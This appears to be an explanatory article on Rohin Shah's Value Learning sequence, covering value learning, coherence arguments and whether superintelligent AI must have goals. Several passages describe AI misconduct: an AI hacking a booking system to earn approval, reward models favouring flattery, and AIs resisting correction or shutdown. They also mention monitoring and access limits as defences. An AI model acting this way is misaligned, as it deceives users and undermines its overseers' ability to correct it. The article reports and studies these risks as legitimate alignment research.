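# Rohin Shah's Value Learning Sequence and Alignment Newsletter

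## What are the Value Learning sequence and the Alignment Newsletter?

The Value Learning sequence is a series of blog posts on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Rohin Shah assembled the series and wrote most of it. He published the posts between 30 October 2018 and 3 February 2019 on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for researchers. Shah asks whether an AI would be safe if it learned a complete account of what humans value, and whether mathematics really shows that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals.

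The Alignment Newsletter, which Shah started in April 2018, was a weekly digest of new alignment research, with summaries and opinions. Shah wrote most of the content, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Alignment Newsletter*. He crossposted the issues to the same forums as the sequence.

Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he began his doctorate in 2014 working on program synthesis (getting a computer to write a program from a description of what it should do) and moved to CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. His thesis work was on assistants that learn to help a user without knowing at first what the user wants, so the sequence's subject was close to his own research. When he gave the talk *What's been happening in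 AI alignment* in his sixth year, the organisers wrote that he was best known for the newsletter.

Shah finished his PhD in 2020 and then joined DeepMind. Older biographies list him as a research scientist there, but he now leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities). *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. In a 2026 interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin introduced Shah as head of AGI alignment and safety. In September 2026, Shah and Anca Dragan published an essay with the new DeepMind Institute on keeping the reasoning of AI systems readable to humans.

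### How the sequence came together

The AI Alignment Forum opened in autumn 2018. Its founders wanted to give alignment researchers a single place to talk and make the field easier for newcomers to enter. They launched it with three sequences on major approaches to alignment. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote one on embedded agency, Paul Christiano of OpenAI wrote and compiled one on iterated amplification, and Shah produced one on value learning.

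In the preface, Shah said his aim was to collect the best public writing on one approach and connect it with a narrative. He planned two halves and had not yet written the second. The sequence he finished three months later had three parts and a conclusion. The dates below come from *Value Learning*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject.

Part one ran from 1 to 11 November 2018 and is about ambitious value learning. This is the plan of learning, from human behaviour, a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) good enough for a far more capable AI to maximize in every situation. Most of this part is other people's work. Shah wrote the opening post and a closing one on future directions, and in between he reposted four older pieces:

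- "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", by Paul Christiano
- "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…", by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute
- "Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification", by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt
- "Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Steinhardt and Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher

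In the comments under the sequence's opening post, *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah told a reader he was going to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. He then corrected himself, saying he would add posts by other people who argued that or a weaker claim.

In the same post, Shah treats ambitious value learning as an answer to the specification problem, which is the problem of defining the behaviour we want from an AI, leaving aside how to compute it. The learner may therefore have infinite computing power and unlimited data, including data on what a person would do in any simulated environment, given fake memories of the life that led up to it. These assumptions remove several problems that would matter in practice. A real system might, for instance, act on its guess about human values before the guess was any good, or meet situations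 so unlike its training data that the learned utility function no longer applied. Shah makes these assumptions because if the plan fails even with them, better engineering alone won't fix it.

Shah wrote all of part two, "Goals vs Utility Functions", which began on 1 December 2018. He explains on the sequence's contents page, *Value Learning*, that the difficulty of ambitious value learning made the arguments for utility functions worth reexamining. His 3 December post, on whether those arguments show that an intelligent AI must have goals, drew more comments than any other post in the sequence, and people were still arguing about it in 2026.

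Part three followed in January 2019, again mostly by Shah, with one more repost from Christiano. It covers narrow value learning, which means learning people's instrumental goals, or what they want within a limited domain, without seeking their complete values. Shah's example in *What is narrow value learning?* is an algorithm that learns what food he likes. He admits that the terms "ambitious" and "narrow" are a bit untidy as a pair, because he defined ambitious value learning by the behaviour it specifies as ideal and narrow value learning by the behaviour a system actually shows. A narrow system that behaved well on every possible input would therefore amount to ambitious value learning plus a working method for carrying it out.

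### The vocabulary

Shah asked only that readers have a passing familiarity with machine learning, but the posts also rely on a few ideas from decision theory.

A **utility function** gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a program. For someone deciding how to spend an evening, seeing a film might score 10, staying at home 6, and going to the cinema to find the film sold out 1.

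**Expected utility** is the average of the possible outcomes' scores, each weighted by its probability. If there is a 70 per cent chance of getting a ticket, setting out for the cinema has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. This is higher than the 6 for staying in, so an expected utility maximizer goes. If the chance is only 50 per cent, the expected utility of going falls to 5.5 and the maximizer stays in.

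A **policy** specifies what an agent would do in every situation it could meet. "Go if the ticket is likely, otherwise stay in" is only a small part of a policy, because a full one would also cover a fire alarm, an unexpected visitor and anything else that could happen that evening or at any other time.

A good part of the later dispute depends on the difference between a **world-state** and a **world-history**. A world-state is a snapshot of the world at one moment, and a world-history is the whole course of events over time. Suppose two people are standing at the finish line of a marathon, and one ran it while the other took the bus. They look the same in a snapshot, so a utility function that scores only the snapshot must give both the same number. A utility function over histories can score them differently. Shah lets the utility functions in the sequence depend on history. He notes that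 rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, typically depend only on states.

**Inverse reinforcement learning** reverses that process by inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. If a colleague walks past the nearest café every morning to reach one three streets away, she presumably likes the second one's coffee more than she minds the walk. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2020), described the scheme to Shah roughly as watching what humans do, working out what they are trying to do, and then trying to do that.

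Ambitious value learning is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, but much of the research on inverse reinforcement learning has the smaller aim of imitating people. A perfect imitator of a human driver drives only as well as the human. Shah's ambitious version tries to learn what the driver cares about, such as arriving and not hitting anyone, so that a more capable system could serve those goals better than the driver can. The difficulty, which part one covers, is that behaviour may not give enough evidence to infer those goals.

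### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Nobody keeps a table of scores in their head, so describing an intelligent agent this way needs some justification. In part one, Shah assumes an AI that maximizes expected utility and works out what follows, but he also mentions the usual justifications. The first he lists is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

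The theorem concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, so setting out for the cinema is one, and staying at home is a lottery with a single certain outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume four things about the agent's preferences:

- *Completeness.* Faced with any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It never finds them impossible to compare.
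- *Transitivity.* If it prefers the film to an evening at home, and the evening at home to a wasted trip, then it prefers the film to the wasted trip.
- *Continuity.* When one outcome falls between two others in its ranking, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one for certain.
- *Independence.* If it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. Mixing the same extra possibility into both sides changes nothing.

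These four assumptions imply that there is a utility function *u* for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, at probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, has expected utility p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four assumptions.

Continuity lets us assign the numbers. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between gambling on the best and worst outcomes and getting the middle one for sure. The filmgoer above, for example, values a night at home exactly as much as a 5-in-9 chance of a ticket. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Any other two numbers would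 work as long as the better outcome gets the higher one.

So the utility function is a summary of preferences. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything, or to have a goal in any ordinary sense of the word. Nor does it have any content about what happens to an agent that breaks the rules. For that people turn to coherence arguments, by which an agent that does not maximize expected utility will follow a strategy that is worse by its own lights. The textbook victim would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. Three pennies later it has the drink it started with. An agent like this is exploitable: anyone who spots the circle can keep collecting. (The later critique *There are no coherence theorems* disputes whether any theorem supports the general claim, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is first on its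 list of those that don't.)

### The argument that Shah set out to examine

With these pieces Shah could state the case for ambitious value learning. He did it most compactly in the closing post of February 2019, as an argument for the importance of AI safety in four steps:

1. We should not be able to exploit an agent much more intelligent than we are. If we could find the weakness, the agent could find it too, and patch it.
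2. Anything that nobody can exploit must be an expected utility maximizer. A superintelligent AI must therefore look like one to us.
3. Even a slightly wrong utility function can lead to catastrophe when something maximizes it.
4. The human utility function is complex and fragile, so it is difficult to get right.

Shah points out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that a superintelligence might leave some flaw in place because fixing it wasn't worth the trouble. The argument about exploitation requires only that we would never notice a flaw we could use.

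The claim about slightly wrong utility functions rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. Suppose a cleaning robot scores higher the less dirt its camera sees. The flaw in this score does little harm if the robot is weak, because it can only raise the score by sweeping, which is what its owner wanted. A much more capable robot might score higher by locking the family out of the house or covering the lens.

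Together, these four points imply that the designers of a superintelligent system can influence only its utility function, because mathematics determines the rest. Safety then depends on finding the right function, or at least an adequate one. Writing it out by hand looks hopeless, since small errors do so much harm. But machine learning is good at picking the correct hypothesis from a vast number of candidates when it has the data, and there is plenty of data on human behaviour, so the argument leads to ambitious value learning.

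Shah was arguing against a line of thought that was familiar at the time. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, the notice for a Cambridge reading group that met ten days after the sequence ended, Adrià Garriga Alonso (2019) called it the "traditional" AI safety research agenda. Garriga Alonso added that, for anyone who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals, it is "almost the only way to solve the problem".

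Shah agrees that we shouldn't expect to outwit a superintelligence, that human values are hard to pin down, and that a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous, at least for an AI whose internal reasoning consists of maximizing a simple one. In part one he grants the whole argument but questions the plan that follows from it, asking whether anyone could learn the right utility function from human behaviour even with unlimited data. In part two he examines the inference that an AI nobody can exploit is an expected utility maximizer, and what we can infer from that description about how the AI will behave. If that inference doesn't support the argument, designers aren't limited to specifying a utility function, and part three covers what else they might build.

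## Can an AI learn what people value by watching what they do?

Ambitious value learning is hard even though it only has to solve the specification problem and Shah allows it unlimited computing power and data. Christiano had described the difficulty in 2015 as "the easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, which is a giant table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought the problem was wide open.

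The difficulty comes from wanting the AI to do better than the person. A more accurate model of the person doesn't solve this, because a perfectly accurate model of a chess player who blunders when short of time will also blunder when short of time. To play better on her behalf, the AI needs an assumption about which of her moves were mistakes, since the moves alone don't show this. In chess, we at least know from the rules what she was trying to do. We have no similar way to know whether a man who works late every night is neglecting his family by mistake or doing what he most wants.

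An assumption of this sort is called a mistake model, and Christiano regards it as the main part of the problem. Researchers commonly assume that people choose well apart from some random noise. But Christiano argues that human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes, and that if we ask what the brain is optimizing, the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what we are trying to learn. He expects human error to be about as hard to describe fully as human behaviour. A crude mistake model may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

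### Cake or salad

Armstrong argues in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that an AI can't learn people's mistakes from the data along with their values without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the full argument. It models a person as a reward function R, which scores the options, and a planner p, which turns the scores into choices. We observe only the policy π, so any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is a candidate.

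Suppose someone picks cake over salad. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward (cake, salad) | Predicted choice | What the person really wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher-scoring option | (1, 0) | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower-scoring option | (0, 1) | Cake | Salad |
| Ignores reward: always takes cake | Any numbers | Cake | Could be anything |

Watching a thousand more lunches would not help, because explanations of all three types can match every choice the person makes. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces that behaviour. An AI that made no assumptions about the planner would have no reason to serve cake rather than salad.

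Knowing how a person works inside doesn't tell us what they value either. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different one. We know its whole program, but we can't tell from it whether the switch overrode the agent's preferences (like forcible brain surgery), freed it from a tiresome obligation, or changed which button it enjoys pressing.

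Scientists often rule out silly hypotheses, like the anti-rational diner, by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Any pair that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the silly pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy. The planner that ignores reward is just the policy plus an instruction to follow it regardless. The perfectly rational version gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational version needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

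A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must include how people go wrong and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They do prove, for any reasonable programming language, that a sensible explanation is about as simple as one in which the person has the opposite values and a planner that reverses them.

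In his introduction to Armstrong's post, Shah warns that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly cover the other ways machine learning favours simple models, although he takes it as a hint that they would fail too.

One commenter objected that the anti-rational theory could be thrown out because they had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. They thought there were plenty of other natural assumptions to choose from, too. Armstrong agreed that any particular silly theory is easy to rule out. But he said that a vast number of wrong theories remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that nobody had written down enough assumptions in enough detail to exclude them. He didn't want to abandon inverse reinforcement learning, and was looking for a way around his own result.

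People read each other's motives fairly well, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an AI could learn values with the right assumptions, and how much harm the wrong ones would do.

### When the model of the person is wrong

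Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last. They set the effort of the work at 1 and use a program to infer how much Alice values finishing. If the program models her as rational apart from random noise, its inference goes wrong, because a rational person would either do the work on the first day or never do it. After she relaxes for six days, the program assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she does finish, the program attributes all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began.

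Steinhardt and Evans also tried a program that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future. This program never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring. It does better because its designers anticipated procrastination and allowed for it.

A model can predict someone's actions accurately and still be wrong about their values, so we can't rely on bad predictions to reveal a bad model. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A program that models the goal correctly, but makes a few small errors about how the person pursues it, could easily score lower. Training for accuracy would then favour the program that has the person's values completely wrong.

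Some of Steinhardt and Evans's other worries, such as having only short snapshots of each person's life, disappear if we have the full policy, but the mistake model remains a problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from the premise that the relationship between what people want and what they do is much more complex than any model in use.

### Learning the biases from data

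Shah had meanwhile tried to overcome Armstrong's result in practice. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn how a person plans and use this to infer what the person wants.

The experiments used simulated people. Each one moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, with some chance of slipping sideways at every step. Some planned perfectly. Others looked only a few steps ahead, misjudged the risk of slipping, or gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one. One type foresaw the temptation and took a long detour to avoid it. Including a noisy version of each, there were twelve types.

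The researchers trained a network to act as the planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. They scored the inferred rewards by finding the best plan for them and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan would earn.

| How the method treats the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
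| Assumes good planning with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks where the true rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Learns it along with the rewards, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learns it along with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with help. Both successful methods rely on people planning the same way across similar tasks. One also requires the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, and the other requires people to be nearly rational. Without any such help, the score falls to 2.6 per cent, much as Armstrong would have predicted, because someone maximizing a reward behaves exactly like someone minimizing its opposite.

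The network was also a poor planner. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, Shah and colleagues recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward with an exact planning algorithm, against 86.9 per cent for the method that learned from known rewards. They concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning biases. Their full results are a bit more favourable to learning. Across all twelve types of simulated person, the exact algorithm averaged only 71.9 per cent, because it did terribly on some of the noisy ones. On the types without noise it did well even when they were biased, probably because the task was more forgiving than recovering real human values is likely to be. Once you know where the best square is, you can go there and stay, however badly the demonstrator planned the route.

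By the time the paper came out, Shah was no longer optimistic about ambitious value learning. He said he had done the work over a year earlier, when he thought that approach was the only option. He still expected the impossibility result to matter only in theory, but he didn't think the paper's method would overcome it.

### Asking people how they want to decide

Another way to make fewer assumptions is to trust only a small part of what people do. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, suggested this in the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*. He had first objected to the simulations with fake memories, arguing that someone given a different past becomes a different person with different values, so there may be no single utility function to find. Shah replied that you could start from the person as they are now and add only new experiences. If even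 that produced conflicting values, he thought no scheme in which an AI maximizes expected utility would work.

Dai then proposed learning in two stages. The AI would first learn how people want to live while they figure out what they value. They might want, for example, a safe place to think, other people to talk to, and an AI that helps without pushing them. The AI would then work out what such lives would be like, and learn the full utility function only from those lives.

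Shah answered that this is also a mistake model. It assumes that people may be wrong in everything they do, except when they say how they want their lives to go. He thought it was better than most mistake models and said it could work. But people might, for example, ask for freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off letting the AI argue with them about their values.

Dai found the comparison a bit of a stretch. He said he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go, and wanted protection from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him safely. Shah agreed that the AI wouldn't find the true utility function this way, but thought it might get close enough for a great future. This is a concession, because it changes the standard from "correct" to "good enough", and it leaves open how close the AI would need to get.

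### Narrower aims and continuing feedback

Shah preferred to stop looking for a complete utility function. People may not have developed criteria for judging situations that nobody has ever faced, so the AI may have nothing to learn yet. Narrow value learning avoids this problem by requiring only good behaviour in a familiar domain. The simplest method is imitation. As Shah points out in *What is narrow value learning?*, an AI can go further by learning from people's judgements, because a supervisor can often recognise good work that she couldn't do herself.

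Christiano distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning by what the system learns, while Shah distinguishes them by how it behaves. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes an ambitious system as one that could keep pursuing your goals if you died tomorrow. A narrow system learns your smaller, more immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment. A commenter noticed that pure imitation counts as narrow under Shah's definition but not under Christiano's. Shah said this was deliberate. He thought both definitions referred to the same thing, because an imitator good enough to be useful would have to learn people's instrumental goals anyway.

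Shah also suggested that AI systems could learn to follow human norms. We don't have to tell a cleaner not to smash the vases, because contracts rely on many unwritten rules. Norms tend to be prohibitions, which makes them useful for avoiding catastrophe. An AI would have to infer norms from what people say and do, because written rules have too many edge cases when read literally. It would also have to keep up as norms changed.

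An AI that maximizes its current best guess at the reward has a reason to resist correction, so another idea is to make it uncertain about the reward, which gives it a reason to ask. Suppose a household robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot asks first and the owner always judges correctly, it goes ahead only when the plan is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. But the robot's behaviour still depends on its mistake model. If it believes its owner answers wrongly 40 per cent of the time, asking is also worth only 2, so there is no point in checking.

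Shah's broadest claim is that any system meant to produce good outcomes over the long term must keep using information about humans to stay on track. Someone's instrumental goals will change over the years, so an AI that learned them once and then acted alone would increasingly pursue goals the person no longer had. By "humans" he means anything we know shares our values, which could include a good enough imitation of a person. A system with a perfect utility function would be an exception, if anyone could find such a function. Otherwise the claim seems right, although relying on feedback has problems: people can't always judge what they see, an AI may influence what they come to want, and it has to assume something about what the feedback means.

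### How the argument has aged

Developers today usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano helped to develop. They show people pairs of answers, train a separate reward model to predict which one people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also write down principles in ordinary language and train the model to follow them. They don't give the model an explicit utility function covering everything people care about.

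Reward modelling still relies on a mistake model. If the reward model gives two answers scores of a and b, the standard method assumes that people prefer the first with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so an answer one point ahead should win about 73 per cent of the time. This is the same assumption of good judgement plus random noise that Shah and colleagues tested in 2019. If people consistently prefer flattery to accuracy, the reward model will give flattery higher scores, as if it were something they value.

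Part of the early worry now looks overdone. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls her fear that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a beautiful house of cards, not knowing that anyone cared about it. Shah worked on this problem in her lab at Berkeley, on the theory that a robot could see that the house of cards was still standing and infer that people wanted it there. Google's Gemini model can now recognize that people would want it left alone. So people ask Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, how an AI that is capable of deceiving us could fail to understand what we want.

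Dragan accepts that the model will probably understand what people want, but she worries that developers have no reliable way to make that understanding the training objective. Suppose you ask an AI to book a table at a full restaurant, and it hacks the booking system to replace someone else's name with yours. You see that you have a reservation and give it a thumbs up, which rewards the hacking, even though the AI may know you wouldn't approve. Dragan says that asking the model what people want is promising, but that we can't yet rely heavily on its answers. When she asked whether it would be right to make people merely think they were happy, one model answered no if it had to explain itself and yes if it didn't.

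The criticism is strongest against anyone who expected machines to miss what is obvious to people. People write constantly about what they want and where they went wrong, so language models trained on that writing may well have absorbed many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought an AI would need. But this does not show that feedback leads to the right values. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025) still lists as an open question whether RLHF would reach a good reward function even if it ran forever.

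Written principles need interpreting too. In *Alignment is social* (2025), Gillian Hadfield argues that a fixed document such as a constitution isn't enough, and that AI systems should adapt to a society's changing norms. Shah wrote something similar about norms in 2019.

Shah's later approach relies much less on inferring values. In 2025 he was the lead author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which proposes two lines of defence against a misaligned AI. One is to train the model well, using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a person decides between them. The other is to monitor the model and restrict what it can access, so that it can do only limited harm if the training has gone wrong.

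## Must a very intelligent AI have goals?

The series of trades in which the agent paid three pennies to get back to its original cup of tea is called a money pump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did much to popularise coherence arguments of this kind among people worried about AI.

If a superintelligence must look to us like an expected utility maximizer, many readers concluded, it must also have a goal, pursue it relentlessly and resist being switched off. In his post of 3 December 2018, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah argues that this last step doesn't follow. (The original title had "imply" where it now has "entail".)

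### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

For any policy, Shah defines a utility function U(h, a), where h is everything that has happened so far and a is the agent's next action. U is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 for every action, so no other policy can score higher.

For example, imagine a robot that twitches twice, each time left or right. Its policy is to twitch left and then right. A policy also has to cover situations that never come up, so suppose that if the robot had twitched right first, it would then twitch left.

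| Twitches | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right (the policy) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy scores 2 and any deviation scores at most 1, so the robot maximizes U perfectly. We could do the same for any other policy.

One commenter, who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction, pointed out that the construction needs a correction if episodes can end early. Suppose the policy is to press a button that ends the episode immediately, which earns 1 point. A robot that leaves the button alone loses that point, but it might then follow the policy for ten more steps and earn 10. To prevent this, U has to stay at 0 forever after any deviation from the policy. Shah agreed and said he had assumed that episodes never end.

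Shah argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, because most of its axioms are about gambles. Here, though, we are only watching an agent whose actions lead to one known history. Without gambles, the axioms require only that preferences don't run in a circle, and we can always satisfy that by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

The agent that swaps drinks in a circle looks foolish because we assume that it cares only about which drink and how many pennies it has. If it cares about the sequence of events, it may have wanted the swaps. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline could claim to have pumped them for money, but they just wanted to visit Paris.

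We could avoid this by requiring that utility depend only on snapshots of the world, but then we couldn't distinguish the marathon runner from the person who took the bus to the finish line. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots.

### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches, such as a random number generator wired to some motors. It isn't trying to do anything, but by the construction above it maximizes expected utility. Nobody can exploit it, because it doesn't seem to want anything.

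A commenter worried that the robot could be dangerous after all, because it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might seize resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that a superintelligence trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat. But a robot that moves its motors according to random numbers won't seize anything. If it breaks, we can say that its utility function gave it a point for breaking at exactly that moment. Both machines maximize some utility function, so knowing that a machine does this doesn't tell us which kind it is.

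Shah answers the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent by saying that, in principle, it could be. It might contain an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many outcomes, without any of this affecting how it moved. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about people, and the original argument was supposed to need only mathematics.

The claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe has the same weakness. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the error isn't catastrophic. Catastrophes come from getting a broad concept wrong in an AI that is already pursuing a goal. Likewise, Steve Omohundro's classic argument that AI systems will protect themselves and acquire resources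 starts from a definition of an AI as a system with goals.

### What counts as a goal?

Shah never formally defines "goal-directed". In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the post before the one on coherence, he compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the best, while the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to any competent player, so only the first seems to have been trying to win.

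So calling a system goal-directed is a prediction about what it will do in new situations. The worry that an AI will stop us from switching it off is a prediction of this kind. Such a prediction may be bad if we talk about goals only because we don't know how the system works. Shah's example is a calculator, which we could describe as aiming to give correct answers. If we smash it with a hammer and ask for 5 + 3, we would expect 8 based on that description, but anyone who knows how calculators work would expect no answer.

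The weak point in Shah's argument is that "follow this exact table of moves" is also a goal in some sense. Shah excludes it as too weird and complicated, and admits he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. But if every behaviour counts as goal-directed, then having a goal is no reason to expect danger, and the argument for catastrophe still fails.

Shah expects an AI that explicitly calculates and maximizes a simple utility function to be dangerous in all the classic ways, and he thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems. But if a superintelligence would have a goal only because people chose to build it that way, they could choose to build something else, whereas if mathematics required it to have one, our only hope would be to give it a good goal.

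### Will people build goal-directed AI anyway?

Shah took up this question in his next post, on 5 January 2019. He thought the best reason to expect goal-directed AI was economic. People have goals and want machines that help achieve them, and an AI that searches for ways to reach a goal can find ones that people would miss. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, did this with a famous move against the champion Lee Sedol. But the AI doesn't need to pursue the goal on its own, as long as the person and the AI pursue it together. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. Shah didn't claim that this was safe, since a powerful AI could do a lot of harm in a day.

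Shah saw another reason in reinforcement learning, whose mathematics describes an agent that maximizes its reward for the rest of time. The systems of 2019 didn't behave much like that. They mostly repeated what had worked in training and did badly in new situations. Training an AI chief executive this way would mean letting it run companies from start to finish, over and over, which would take far too long. Shah guessed that developers would need some other method, and that it might not produce a goal-directed system.

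He gave less weight to the fact that humans, the only generally intelligent agents we know, have goals. That is a sample of one, or a few more if you count animals such as octopuses, and evolution produced all of them by blind search. The argument that goals make an AI easier to predict baffled him. You can predict that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will beat you without knowing his moves, but the same prediction about an AI would not be very reassuring.

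What else could people build? Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, lists three possibilities:

- An AI that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It would let you change your mind halfway through a task, because it would know that you don't want it to stop you.
- A corrigible AI, in Christiano's sense of one that tries to help people and lets them correct it.
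- Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's proposal for many limited systems that work together. One might spend an hour making a long-term plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step.

Shah admitted that he didn't know how to build these. He also warned against redescribing them as goals, such as "follow orders without doing anything people would call crazy", because that raises the worry about getting the goal slightly wrong. He hoped that common sense could instead be part of how a system reasons, so that the worry wouldn't apply.

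Wei Dai wasn't convinced that this was more promising. Researchers already had some theory of goal-directed agents, but it was unclear whether a theory of corrigibility was even possible. Goal-directed agents are also efficient without further effort, and competition might push the alternatives to become goal-directed too. An AI that keeps deferring to people also inherits their weaknesses, such as being open to manipulation. Shah mostly agreed about the advantages but was more optimistic, because he thought an informal solution could be good enough. He also hoped to convince developers that goal-directed systems were too dangerous to be efficient. He conceded that if people become corrupted early on, an AI with the goal of deferring to idealised humans could recover, and it wasn't clear that his alternatives could.

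Dai had also questioned whether an AI imitating a goal-directed person could avoid being goal-directed itself, since it would have to do much the same thinking to predict what the person would do in a new situation. Shah replied that an assistant helping a person with one goal would switch to another when the person did, so it had no reason to defend the first. He later stopped calling such a system "not goal-directed", though he still thought this difference was important.

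### Is there a pressure towards goals?

Grace accepts that a superintelligence with no goals is logically possible. She objects that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. Whether an agent is coherent depends on what it actually wants, so an outsider can't show that it is coherent just by inventing a utility function that fits its behaviour.

Her example is an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits the owner to evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. We could explain these choices by saying that the program loves agreeing to things, but if it really wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, and its designers have a reason to change it.

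Grace expects such changes to make a system more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball inconsistently, at ten blue balls one moment and fifteen the next, will probably settle on something like twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting one exact sequence of trades for its own sake. It will also waste less, and so push harder towards whatever it already wanted. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

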